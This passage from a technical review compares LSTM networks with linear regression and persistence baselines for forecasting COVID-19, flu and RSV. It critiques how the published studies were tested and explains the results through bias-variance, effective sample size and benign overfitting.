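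| Forecast for the next day | LSTM | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily count, average miss in cases | 43.5 | 74.1 |
| Daily count, MAPE | 8.76% | 14.02% |
| Seven-day average, average miss in cases | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Seven-day average, MAPE | 1.87% | 1.74% |

Repeating the previous value did slightly better than the LSTM's 1.87%, which would look like the LSTM's greatest success without the last column. Tomorrow's seven-day average shares six of its seven days with today's, so there is very little left to forecast.

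The same figures provide a harder test for the daily count. When the window moves forward by a day, one new count enters and the count from a week earlier drops out. If $m_t$ is the seven-day average,

$$m_{t+1} - m_t = \frac{I_{t+1} - I_{t-6}}{7} .$$

Persistence had an error of 7.94 cases when forecasting the seven-day average. That average changes each day by one-seventh of the difference between the new count and the count a week earlier, so those two counts differed by about 7 × 7.94 = 56 cases. Repeating last week's count for the same day would therefore have been more accurate than ordinary persistence, which had an error of 74 cases, probably because testing and reporting follow a weekly rhythm. The LSTM is still more accurate, but its error is about 22% lower than that of the weekly forecast, compared with 41% lower than that of ordinary persistence.

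### Uneven tuning

Pal and colleagues searched for the best network for each country with Bayesian optimization, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. They ran 300 rounds of it, varying the number of layers and units, the learning rate and other settings. The other models got no such search, apart from one set of networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. These are the RMSEs for the last 25 days, averaged over countries:

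| Model | Cases | Recoveries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, tuned for each country | 1,103.5 | 329.0 | 101.9 |
| GRU, tuned | 1,275.0 | 422.9 | 100.2 |
| Lasso | 1,905.9 | 333.4 | 175.3 |
| GRU, untuned | 2,605.3 | 923.0 | 163.5 |
| LSTM with a convolutional network | 2,605.4 | 1,305.3 | 269.5 |
| Linear regression | 2,705.6 | 856.6 | 427.2 |
| Residual recurrent network | 2,905.4 | 1,109.5 | 242.3 |

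Pal and colleagues conclude that shallow networks suit small datasets and very deep ones fail on them. But they did not tune the deep networks, and tuning alone halved the GRU's error in cases. Their shallow networks also had many weights. The one for the United States had three layers of 171 units, or nearly 590,000 weights if it took in the three daily series, and was trained on 169 days of data.

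More seriously, they tuned on the test data. They searched for the network with the lowest error on active cases over the last 25 days, used the error on those same days to decide when to stop training, and reported the error on those days in the table. With 300 tries per country, some network was bound to fit those days well. Linear regression was also at a disadvantage because a single model had to cover all 180 countries, from the smallest to the United States, while each country had its own LSTM. Even so, the lasso nearly matched the tuned LSTM on recoveries.

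Sboev and colleagues did the reverse. They trained the LSTM on many regions at once, because they thought one region had too little data for it, and gave each region its own linear regression. Each regression had to learn 15 weights from overlapping sums of cases. In the first of the five test rounds, at the 42-day horizon, each region had only about 36 training rows, while the LSTM that used both countries had more than 8,000. The lack of pooling probably hurt linear regression here, whereas pooling hurt it in the first study. Readers of either study can't tell how much of the LSTM's lead came from the network and how much from the way the data were arranged.

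The flu comparison has a similar gap, because it gives no score for persistence. Amendolara and colleagues tuned their LSTM by hand, choosing the training period, inputs and number of lags based on the error on test weeks. Software packages built and tuned the other models automatically, and the researchers admit this may have widened the LSTM's lead. A sound linear regression would be unlikely to have twice the LSTM's error one week ahead. If it receives the latest ILI figure, it can learn to copy it, and so should do about as well as persistence or better. Without a persistence score, a reader cannot tell whether the LSTM was very good or the other models were badly set up.

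Careless tuning of the LSTM can also favor the linear model. Mahmud and colleagues gave the Malaysian LSTM one layer of 200 units (161,600 weights) and trained it for 200 passes on 180 days of data. They considered sizes from 100 to 400 units, so even the smallest network would have had about 40,000 weights. The LSTM's forecasts of deaths had a MAPE of 42%, against 14% for ARIMA, but a network of eight or sixteen units might have done much better.

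### One random start and one wave

Yunita, Pratama and colleagues (2025), in *Performance analysis of neural network architectures for time series forecasting*, point out that most studies of hybrid recurrent networks train them only once, from one set of random starting weights. They trained nine recurrent designs 100 times each. On 634 days of COVID-19 cases in Jakarta, the best-ranked network had an average RMSE of 1.149 on a transformed scale, with a standard deviation of 0.176. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of that network would typically differ in RMSE by about 17%. On a series of 3,625 monthly sunspot counts, the standard deviation was less than 4% of the average. Across all their datasets, the nine designs did not differ significantly.

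The Indian networks varied even more. In the chronological test for Delhi, the encoder–decoder's RMSE averaged 435, with a standard deviation of 185. A researcher who trained it only once could have reported an excellent score or a terrible one. The flu study may have the same problem. Amendolara and colleagues report an error of 0.163 for a model that used only ILI, temperature and precipitation, but 0.341 for what appears to be the same setup in their next experiment. If chance caused that gap, it could also explain most of the smaller differences they used to choose their inputs.

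Repeated training does not help if all the test days come from the same phase of an epidemic. The Toronto test periods cover a wave that was mostly rising, and the Indian test covers one that was mostly falling. A model that always guesses a little high would do well on the Toronto tests and badly on the Indian one. The Toronto models also used the day of the year as an input. With less than a year of data, that input only counts the days, and a network could learn from it that cases rise as autumn goes on, which would have worked until the wave turned. Pal and colleagues tested every country on the same 25 days, from July 9 to August 2, 2020.

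### Data that nobody had at the time

Health agencies correct their counts for weeks after publishing them, and researchers who download a series later get the corrected version. Someone forecasting in real time has only the first, incomplete figures for the most recent days, which matter most to a short-term forecast.

The Toronto study is an extreme case. Its daily count is an estimate of how many cases began each day, rather than how many the authorities announced. Silver and Digamarthi estimate that a positive test is registered 3 to 28 days after infection, with an average of 14, so a forecaster would have known only a fraction of a day's cases that evening. The LSTM and persistence both received the complete count, so the comparison between them is fair, but neither could have achieved errors this low in November 2020.

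Weather can leak into a test in the same way. Amendolara and colleagues added the next week's actual temperature as an input to imitate a weather forecast, and found that future climate data greatly improved the results. Real weather forecasts contain errors, so the true benefit would be smaller. Hong and Baker also used observed weather in their tests and list this among their limitations. This limitation matters most for their forecasts of up to a year or more, which rely on weather and calendar data without any recent RSV counts. For one-week-ahead forecasts, the models used the previous 16 weeks of weather and RSV admissions. The admissions data are probably the bigger problem there, because they come from state hospital databases that are compiled after the fact.

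Such leaks may well leave the models' ranking unchanged if every model receives the same finished data. But a flexible model like the LSTM can make more use of a strong predictor that would be unavailable in practice, and we can't tell from these tests whether it did.

### Which wins hold up?

The RSV result is the strongest of the LSTM's wins over a linear model. Hong and Baker trained on the first 70% of each state's record and tested on the rest, which is about two seasons in the states with the shortest records. All the models had the same 16-week window. The relative error in this table is the sum of all misses divided by the sum of all admissions:

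| Model | Mean r² over 34 states | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Convolutional network | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Ridge regression | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The gap in r² between the LSTM and ridge regression is small, but the LSTM's relative error is more than a quarter lower, so its advantage is probably real. Its memory may not be the reason, though, because XGBoost has no internal state and did better still. When Hong and Baker tested the models on states they had never seen, XGBoost kept an r² of 0.88 while the LSTM's fell to 0.67. The linear model more likely did worse because it couldn't capture nonlinear effects, such as responding differently to a rise in October and a rise in February. A persistence baseline would have made the result firmer.

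The American and Russian comparison also stands, with a narrower meaning. Sboev and colleagues forecast the total number of cases over the coming weeks in five successive periods, and they included simple methods that are hard to beat. One was persistence, here today's count multiplied by the number of days. Another was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average that gives recent days the most weight and adds a trend that gradually flattens. The MAPEs, averaged over regions and periods, were:

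| Model | US, 14 days | US, 28 days | US, 42 days | Russia, 14 days | Russia, 28 days | Russia, 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 60.1 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Exponential smoothing of daily counts | 44.9 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 47.6 |
| Linear regression | 57.8 | 125.0 | 191.2 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 84.2 |
| LSTM trained on both countries | 30.8 | 41.0 | 49.7 | 17.9 | 30.0 | 36.5 |

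Linear regression lost to persistence almost everywhere, so beating it is weak evidence for the LSTM. MAPE also penalizes linear regression heavily, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit. The LSTM's lead over exponential smoothing is better evidence. That lead is large in the United States and at six weeks in Russia, but at two weeks in Russia it is only 0.6 points, and the LSTM's variation between runs isn't reported. Another LSTM design, trained on the same two countries, had an error of 24.9% there and lost to persistence. The dates Sboev and colleagues give leave 41 days for the last test period, so it is unclear how they scored 42-day forecasts in it. Their results support a pooled LSTM for forecasts of a month or more, but don't show that an LSTM beats a linear regression trained on the same pooled data, because nobody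 fitted one.

The LSTM's win on Toronto's daily counts also passes most of the checks, since the tests were chronological and the LSTM beat even a forecast that reused last week's figure. It also beat a decision tree with linear regressions at its leaves, which had a MAPE of 10.48% with the same kinds of input. But Silver and Digamarthi chose the network's design in an earlier experiment that used November and December 2020, so the later test periods were not entirely unseen data. The win for the 180 country-specific LSTMs fails the checks because the tuning used the test days. The flu result is unproven until someone repeats the comparison with persistence and a properly fitted regression.

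In Mahmud and colleagues' study of Malaysia, the linear model beat the LSTM. They tested on the last 39 days of the record, using daily figures instead of running totals. ARIMA had a lower RMSE than the LSTM for cases (1,603 against 1,831), recoveries (1,994 against 2,878) and deaths (60 against 156). In their discussion section, the researchers state the opposite and cite percentage errors for the hybrid that do not match the tables. The hybrid, in which an LSTM forecasts ARIMA's errors and the two outputs are added, had an RMSE of 1,582 for cases, about 1% better than ARIMA alone. A significance test favored the hybrid over ARIMA only for deaths, where the hybrid's MAPE was worse (15.3% against 14.4%). The p-value of 0.02 is what a test on seven forecasts would give, so the test probably covers a single week.

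Results that favor linear models deserve the same suspicion. In the Malaysian study, ARIMA beat an oversized network over one short test period, with no persistence baseline for comparison. In the 71-country study, a poor stopping rule limited the networks' performance, and the LSTM in the Iranian study may never have received a sequence as input. None of these results shows that a linear model would have beaten a well-built LSTM.

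The amount of data still separates the two groups of studies fairly well. Linear models won with 37 to 258 days of data on a new disease. The two best-supported LSTM wins used six or more years of weekly records and two years of daily records pooled over 137 regions. Toronto is the exception. The LSTM won there with 306 days of data from a single area, but it had many more inputs than the persistence forecast and only had to predict one day ahead.

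## Why does a flexible model do worse when observations are few?

A fitted model's weights, and therefore its forecasts, depend on which days were recorded and on the reporting errors in those days' counts. Chance differences in the data change a flexible model's forecasts more than a rigid one's. A flexible model can therefore be right on average but have a larger error on a typical day than a crude rule that always forecasts slightly too low.

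### Noise, bias and variance

Let tomorrow's count be $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$. Here $x$ holds the inputs, $f(x)$ is the best possible forecast from them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting a model to one training record gives a forecast $\hat f(x)$. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of that forecast over all the records the outbreak could have produced. The miss then has three parts:

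$$y - \hat f = \varepsilon + (f - \bar f) + (\bar f - \hat f).$$

Squaring this and averaging removes the cross-products, because tomorrow's noise is independent of the training record and $\bar f - \hat f$ averages zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

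Noise is the part of tomorrow's count that can't be predicted from the inputs, such as whether a laboratory sends in its results today or tomorrow, so it limits how accurate any model using those inputs can be. Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's forecasts over all possible training records. Persistence, which repeats the latest count, is biased during growth because it always forecasts too few cases. Variance is the error caused by accidents in the training record. For example, one late batch of test results can change the slope of a fitted trend and therefore the forecast.

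In an invented example, there are 100 new cases today, the best possible forecast for tomorrow is 105, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cases. Persistence, which repeats today's count, forecasts 100 whatever the training record, so it has a bias of 5 cases and no variance. A network has no bias, but its forecasts vary from one training record to another with a standard deviation of 8 cases. The network's expected squared error is therefore 164 (8² + 10²), compared with 125 (5² + 10²) for persistence. Quadrupling the number of independent training rows typically cuts the network's variance to about a quarter, which would reduce its error to about 116.

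| Forecast | Noise | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 100 | 25 | 0 | 125 | 11.2 |
| Network, short record | 100 | 0 | 64 | 164 | 12.8 |
| Network, record four times as long | 100 | 0 | 16 | 116 | 10.8 |

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) argue in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* that flexible methods learn spurious patterns when samples are small. They use this to explain an earlier comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, in which most machine-learning methods failed to beat a simple seasonal rule. The 1,045 monthly series in that comparison had only 66 to 144 observations each.

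### What each input costs a linear regression

For linear regression the variance has an exact formula. Suppose the true relation is linear, the rows are independent, and the inputs are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with mean zero. With $p$ inputs and $n$ training rows, the expected squared error on a new row is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right), \qquad n > p+1 .$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof:

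1. For given training inputs $X$, the errors in the fitted weights have mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$.
2. Over all Gaussian training inputs, $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ averages $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.
3. On a new row, the errors in the weights add $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\{\Sigma(X^\top X)^{-1}\}$ to the squared error. After averaging, $\Sigma$ and its inverse cancel to the identity matrix, whose trace is $p$.

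On the training rows themselves, the squared error averages $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, so it falls as inputs are added. With 33 rows, about as many as each fold of the Iranian study had for training, the two errors move apart quickly:

| Inputs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91σ² | 1.10σ² |
| 10 | 0.70σ² | 1.45σ² |
| 20 | 0.39σ² | 2.67σ² |
| 30 | 0.09σ² | 16σ² |

So linear regression also overfits when it has many inputs. The Iranian regression had ten, and the constant that the formula leaves out would make its error slightly larger. For the same reason, *Designing for Prediction* (2026) warns that the r² statistical software commonly reports, which is calculated on the training data, is a biased estimate. It also shows that r² no longer equals the squared correlation when the forecasts are for new data. For example, forecasts that are always double the true count correlate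 perfectly with it but can have a very low r².

Adding inputs can still improve forecasts if they explain enough. With 33 rows, going from three inputs to ten helps only if the seven new ones remove at least 24% of the variance that the first three left unexplained (1 − 1.103/1.455). With 180 independent rows, they need to remove only 4%. A weather series or a Google search term that is useless in the fifth week of an outbreak may therefore be useful after six months.

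Because $\Sigma$ cancels in the proof, correlations between the inputs do not raise the error. The large, offsetting search weights in the Iranian regression could therefore give reasonable forecasts, as long as the searches they apply to still rose and fell together. If searches for hand sanitizer fell while searches for antiseptic rose, the large weights would no longer offset each other, and the forecast could be far off.

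Real inputs are rarely Gaussian, but this is unlikely to make the error much lower. Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that for any distribution of inputs, no method can guarantee an extra error below $\sigma^2 p/(n-p+1)$ for every set of true weights. With ten inputs and 33 rows, this bound is $0.42\sigma^2$, slightly below the $0.45\sigma^2$ of the Gaussian case. The problem gets harder when a few rows have much more influence on the fit than the rest, as the days around a peak do in case data.

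Mourtada also proves that least squares gives the best possible guarantee when the forecaster knows nothing about the true weights. But epidemic forecasters know that yesterday's count probably deserves a weight near one and that most other weights are probably small. The lasso and ridge regression use the second assumption, and persistence uses both, so these methods can beat ordinary least squares on a short record.

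### Neighboring days are not independent evidence

The error formula assumes independent rows, but today's case count is usually close to yesterday's. Suppose each day's deviation from the average is $\rho$ times the previous day's deviation plus fresh noise. Days that are $k$ apart then have a correlation of $\rho^k$. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the average by

$$1 + 2(\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} .$$

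Dividing the number of days by this factor gives the effective sample size, $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) uses it to compare series with different amounts of correlation. At $\rho = 0.95$ the factor is 39, so 180 days provide as much information about the average as 4.6 independent days. An exact expression for finite series, from *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (Benhamou, 2018), gives 5.2 independent days.

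Half a year of counts is worth five data points only for estimating the mean, which is all the formula covers, as the title of R Documentation's *Effective sample size for estimating the mean* indicates. For two such series, *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) finds that the variance of their estimated correlation rises 19.5-fold at $\rho = 0.95$, so 180 days are worth about nine. The estimated weight on yesterday's count loses no precision if each day's noise is independent. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/n}$, or 0.023 here, compared with 0.075 if the days were uncorrelated.

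When choosing inputs, it matters that a short record can be enough to estimate how today's count depends on yesterday's but contains much less evidence about how cases respond to slow-moving outside factors such as temperature. Forecasting further ahead also reduces the evidence. Two-week forecasts made on neighboring days share 13 of their 14 days, so one unexpected cluster of cases affects many rows at once. A 180-day record contains only about 13 separate two-week periods.

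Gahtan and Bronstein stress that effective sample size has no unique definition. In one calculation, they take about 18,000 training examples from a series with a correlation of 0.8 and keep only those far enough apart to be nearly independent, which leaves about 230. The formula for the mean would give 2,000. They also trained convolutional networks on artificial and physiological series. Among series of equal length, those with stronger correlation had a larger gap between training and test error, but among series of equal effective size, they could have a smaller one. A strongly correlated series needs many more raw observations to reach the same effective size. For an effective size of 100, a series with a correlation of 0.9 needs 1,900 points, while one with a correlation of 0.2 needs 150. The formula for the mean therefore probably understates how much a network can learn from a correlated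 series.

All these calculations assume a stationary series, one whose average and correlations stay the same over time. A first wave has no stable average to estimate, so the figure of five points only illustrates how little new information each day adds.

The full table in the 71-country study had thousands of rows, but the fixed facts about each country were repeated across them, so the row count overstates how much data there is for estimating the effects of those facts. A regression with the 36 facts as inputs and one row for each of 57 countries (80% of the total) would have an expected error of 2.8σ².

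### Training a network adds errors of its own

Least squares normally gives one set of coefficients, but a network with 3,617 weights can usually fit 33 rows in infinitely many ways, and these fits give different forecasts for the next day. The variance of the network's forecasts therefore comes partly from the data and partly from the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training rows.

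In the invented example, suppose 40 of the network's 64 units of variance come from the random seed. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks trained with different seeds would cut those 40 units to 4 and the total squared error from 164 to 128, about the same as the error of the persistence forecast. The other 24 units of variance would remain because all ten networks were trained on the same record.

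The forecaster must also choose the number of layers and units, the learning rate and when to stop training, usually by comparing errors on validation days. With $v$ independent validation days and normally distributed errors, the measured squared error has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/v}$, which is 38% for two weeks and 7% for a year. Comparing two networks on the same days is easier than measuring either one's error, because some of the random variation affects both. But two weeks of similar days still can't reliably separate settings whose true errors differ by 10%.

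Holding back those days also leaves the network less training data, which can increase its error. In a regression with ten inputs, for example, setting aside seven of 33 rows raises the expected error from 1.45σ² to 1.67σ². During an outbreak, the most recent days are the most useful for both validation and training. The same problem arises when a forecaster chooses the lags or penalty size for a linear regression, but a regression has far fewer settings to choose.

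Training a model step by step can give less accurate forecasts than solving for its weights directly, even when the model is linear. In *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, Toner and Darlow (2024) proved that several popular forecasting models with different designs are all essentially linear regression, some with the added restriction that the weights sum to one. Researchers normally train these models step by step, as they do neural networks. Toner and Darlow compared this with the direct solution on eight standard datasets, including electricity use, traffic, weather and exchange rates, at four forecast horizons each. The direct solution was better in 23 of the 32 cases, though often by only 1% or 2%.

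Exchange rates, the smallest dataset, were an exception. A plain linear model trained step by step had a squared error of 0.717 at the longest horizon, with a standard deviation of 0.170 between seeds. The direct solution gave the same answer every time, but its error was 1.392. The stepwise training kept the weights that did best on validation data, so it could stop before reaching the least-squares solution. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) points out that stopping early works much like the penalty in ridge regression.

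The exchange-rate model had 720 inputs and about 5,120 training rows. For a model of that size, the formula for independent rows gives an error only 16% above the noise. The actual excess was far larger, probably because exchange rates drift and neighboring rows overlap. Normalizing each input window, which forces the weights to sum to one, lowered the error of the direct solution to 0.992. None of the eight datasets concerns disease, and all are much longer than an outbreak record, so the comparison is better evidence about training methods than about epidemics.

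### Can a model with more weights than data forecast well?

Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, fit those examples perfectly and still predict well. Researchers call this benign overfitting. They have also found a pattern called double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the smallest size that can fit every training example, and then falls again. These findings are the main objection to blaming an LSTM's failures on its thousands of weights.

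A flexible model need not do worse when observations are few. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model can be as flexible as we like if it is biased toward simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with powers of $x$ up to the fifteenth and a penalty that grows with the power, so the higher powers are used only when they are needed to fit the data. On small samples it forecast about as well as a simple quadratic, and on large ones about as well as a fifteenth-order polynomial without the penalty.

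The number of weights is also a poor measure of a fitted model's complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reexamined well-known examples of double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree example, earlier researchers grew a single tree until it fitted the training data, then added weights by averaging many full-grown trees. The averaging caused the second fall in error. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the effective number of parameters used for new predictions, the usual U-shaped curve returned. They did not study deep networks, but their result is a good reason not to conclude from "4,608 weights and 33 rows" alone that a model must fail.

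Linear regression shows what happens past the peak. With more inputs than rows, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Hastie and colleagues analyze its bias and variance. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and true weights that explain $s$ times as much variance as the noise, the expected test error is

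$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{n}{p-n-1} + s\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\right), \qquad p > n+1 .$$

The middle term shrinks as the noise spreads over more weights. The last term grows, because 33 rows can reveal only 33 of the $p$ directions in which the true weights might point. For $n = 33$ and $s = 5$:

| Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45σ² |
| 30 | 16σ² |
| 40 | 7.4σ² |
| 60 | 4.5σ² |
| 330 | 5.6σ² |
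| 3,300 | 5.96σ² |
| None (always predicting the mean) | 6σ² |

The error falls again after the peak but stays far above the error with ten inputs. If the signal is no stronger than the noise ($s \le 1$), the model never predicts better than the mean past the peak. This case is relevant to outbreaks because persistence already gives a rough forecast of tomorrow's count. A useful model must improve on that forecast by predicting the change from one day to the next, and much of that change is noise.

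Hastie and colleagues also found cases where a very large model is best, such as when a smaller model would leave out inputs that matter, or when many inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, since each new input then helps the model estimate them. Some epidemic data fit the second case, such as hundreds of search terms that may all reflect the same rise in infections. But an LSTM that receives three daily series still has only three measurements a day, however many weights it has.

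### Do outbreak records meet the conditions?

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when a perfect fit to noisy data does no harm. They assume independent rows and the solution with the smallest weights. The inputs must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others, so that the model can hide the noise where it barely affects new predictions. The extra error is at least proportional to

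$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of important directions and $R$ measures how many unimportant ones there are. With 33 rows, $k$ would have to be far below 33 and $R$ in the hundreds or thousands. A regression on 14 lags has only 14 directions altogether, so its overfitting cannot be benign in this sense. It is harder to say how many directions an LSTM offers. Its training may not lead to the solution with the smallest weights either, since Adam, the method used in the 71-country study, adjusts each weight at its own rate.

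Benign overfitting can occur even when days are correlated. Nakakita and Imaizumi (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization*, extend the theory to stationary Gaussian series with far more inputs than observations. The error shrinks as fast as it does with independent data if correlations die out quickly, but more slowly if they persist. The variance also rises when some combinations of successive days barely vary. Seven-day averages make this more likely because their windows overlap.

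Outbreak records most clearly violate the stationarity requirement, because testing expands, restrictions begin and end, people become immune, and new variants replace old ones. A model trained during growth then has to forecast a peak, and none of these theorems covers test data that differ so much from the training data.

A short record also limits what Wilson's argument can promise. He uses a mathematical bound on a model's average loss for new data when the rows are independent. If a fitted model can be written in $C$ bits and its loss lies in a range of width $\Delta$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the loss exceeds the training loss by at most

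$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For a model of 100 bits and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.05Δ with 33 rows, which guarantees nothing, and 0.10Δ with 3,300 rows. The bound includes the number of rows but not the number of weights. A flexible model can still do well on 33 rows if it is biased toward the right kind of solution, but the forecaster has to build in that bias because 33 rows are too few to show which kind is right.

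There is some direct evidence from flu data. Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, retrained three transformers, networks that relate all the time steps in a window to one another, on nine standard datasets. One of these records influenza-like illness. The original researchers had trained for at most ten passes and stopped after three without improvement on the validation data. Assandri and colleagues allowed 1,000 passes. These are the squared errors on the flu data before and after the change:

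| Horizon | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 3.23 → 2.63 | 3.48 → 3.56 | 5.76 → 5.25 |
| 36 weeks | 2.68 → 2.32 | 3.10 → 3.00 | 4.76 → 4.80 |
| 48 weeks | 2.62 → 2.31 | 2.67 → 3.08 | 4.76 → 5.04 |
| 60 weeks | 2.86 → 2.57 | 2.77 → 2.90 | 5.26 → 5.28 |

FEDformer improved at every horizon, so early stopping can end training too soon. The other two models improved at only one horizon each. Informer's validation error on the flu data fell, rose and fell again, but this second descent rarely led to better forecasts. Assandri and colleagues also kept the learning rate from shrinking after the fifth pass, so FEDformer may have improved because the original model had too little training, rather than because of double descent.

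Drift also breaks the assumptions behind the error formula for linear regression. Once testing rules or the virus have changed, old rows can make any model's forecasts worse. But a regression on three lags has few coefficients to re-estimate. With thirty independent rows from the new conditions, its expected squared error would be only 12% above the noise variance.

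## Why does a linear rule suit epidemic curves, and where does it fail?

Linear regression does well on short records because it has both low variance and low bias. Its bias is low, even with so few weights, because during much of an epidemic the number of new cases is close to a weighted sum of earlier case counts.

### Exponential growth is a linear rule

When each infected person infects about the same number of others, new cases grow by a constant percentage a day. With a growth rate of $r$ a day, $I_t = I_0e^{rt}$, so

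$$I_{t+1} = e^{r} I_t .$$

Exponential growth, $I_{t+1} = e^rI_t$, is a linear regression with one lag, a weight of $e^r$ and a constant of zero. At $r = 0.10$ per day, the weight is 1.105 and cases double every 6.9 days ($\ln 2/r$). Forecasts $K$ days ahead are also linear, with $I_{t+K} = e^{rK}I_t$, and the cumulative total needs two lags, with $C_{t+1} = (1+e^r)C_t - e^rC_{t-1}$. As long as the growth rate stays constant, linear regression has no bias for any of these targets, while a tanh network has to approximate the linear relationship with curved functions.

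A linear rule with two lags can forecast both growth and decline with the same weights. The rule $I_{t+1} = 2.01I_t - I_{t-1}$ is exact whether cases grow or shrink at a rate of 0.10 a day. After 100 and 110.5 cases on successive days it forecasts 122.1, and after 100 and 90.5 it forecasts 81.9. It does not predict the day when growth turns into decline, but its forecasts are correct again once both lags come from the decline.

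Epidemiologists describe transmission with the renewal equation, which has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}[I_t] = R_t\sum_{s\ge 1} w_s I_{t-s} .$$

$R_t$ is the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects under current conditions. The weights $w_s$ add up to 1 and give the share of those infections that happen $s$ days later. If $R_t$ is constant, each product $Rw_s$ is a fixed number, and the equation is a linear regression of the series on its own past values, or lags. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020) describes it as an autoregressive process with known coefficients. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (2020) adds a term for infections that arrive from outside. If they arrive at a steady rate, that term is the regression's intercept.

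*Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* uses a serial interval, the time from one person's symptoms to those of someone they infect, with a mean of 3.6 days and a standard deviation of 1.6. A gamma distribution with these values, rounded to whole days, gives the following weights:

| Days earlier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
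| Share of infections, $w_s$ | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Regression weight if $R = 1.3$ | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A regression fitted to a short record is unlikely to recover these weights, but it doesn't need to. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the growth rate for a gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$ as $r = b(R^{1/a}-1)$, which is about 0.075 a day here. A single lag with a weight of $e^{0.075} = 1.078$ therefore forecasts steady growth as well as all the weights in the table. The Iranian regression was close to such a rule, with a weight of 1.03 on the previous day's cases.

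The two methods differ in how long they hold $R$ constant. Epidemiologists usually take the $w_s$ from other studies and estimate only $R$, over a moving window of typically seven days (*Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*). An ordinary regression estimates every weight from all the training data, so it averages over all the values $R$ took during that period. Refitting it on recent weeks brings it closer to the epidemiologists' method but leaves fewer rows for estimating the weights.

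An early COVID-19 experiment gives some support to the idea that linear rules have low bias. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, trained several models on data up to May 6, 2020, and forecast the next 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases. The models predicted the daily growth factor, the ratio of one day's smoothed count to the previous day's, and each forecast became an input for the next day's:

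| Model | Error in 14-day total, as a share of the true total | Error in next-day growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| MLP | 2.47 | 0.77 |

Linear regression was the worst of the four models at predicting the next day's growth factor but the best over two weeks. Smoothed counts rarely change by half overnight, so a few extreme days probably dominate the next-day errors. The MLP's average error over 14 days had a standard error of 1.22 across ten training runs, so some runs must have produced very large errors. All four models used default software settings and were tested on only one period. An LSTM with epidemic structure built in had an error of 0.42.

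### Forecasting above the highest count so far

In a growing outbreak, case counts reach a new high almost every day, so the model has to forecast from inputs larger than any in its training data. Linear regression applies the same weights whatever the case count, so a weight of 1.105 turns 1,000 cases into 1,105 and 100,000 into 110,500.

An LSTM's outputs $h_j$ always lie between −1 and 1. If a weighted sum with weights $v_j$ turns them into a forecast, then

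$$\hat y = b + \sum_j v_jh_j < b + \sum_j |v_j| .$$

Training fixes the bound on the right-hand side, and no input can push the forecast above it. An MLP whose last hidden layer uses tanh units has the same kind of bound. Adding layers after the LSTM doesn't remove the bound, because a continuous function of bounded values is bounded. The LSTM's internal state can keep growing, as *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) points out in a study of counting tasks, but the tanh bounds it before it reaches the output.

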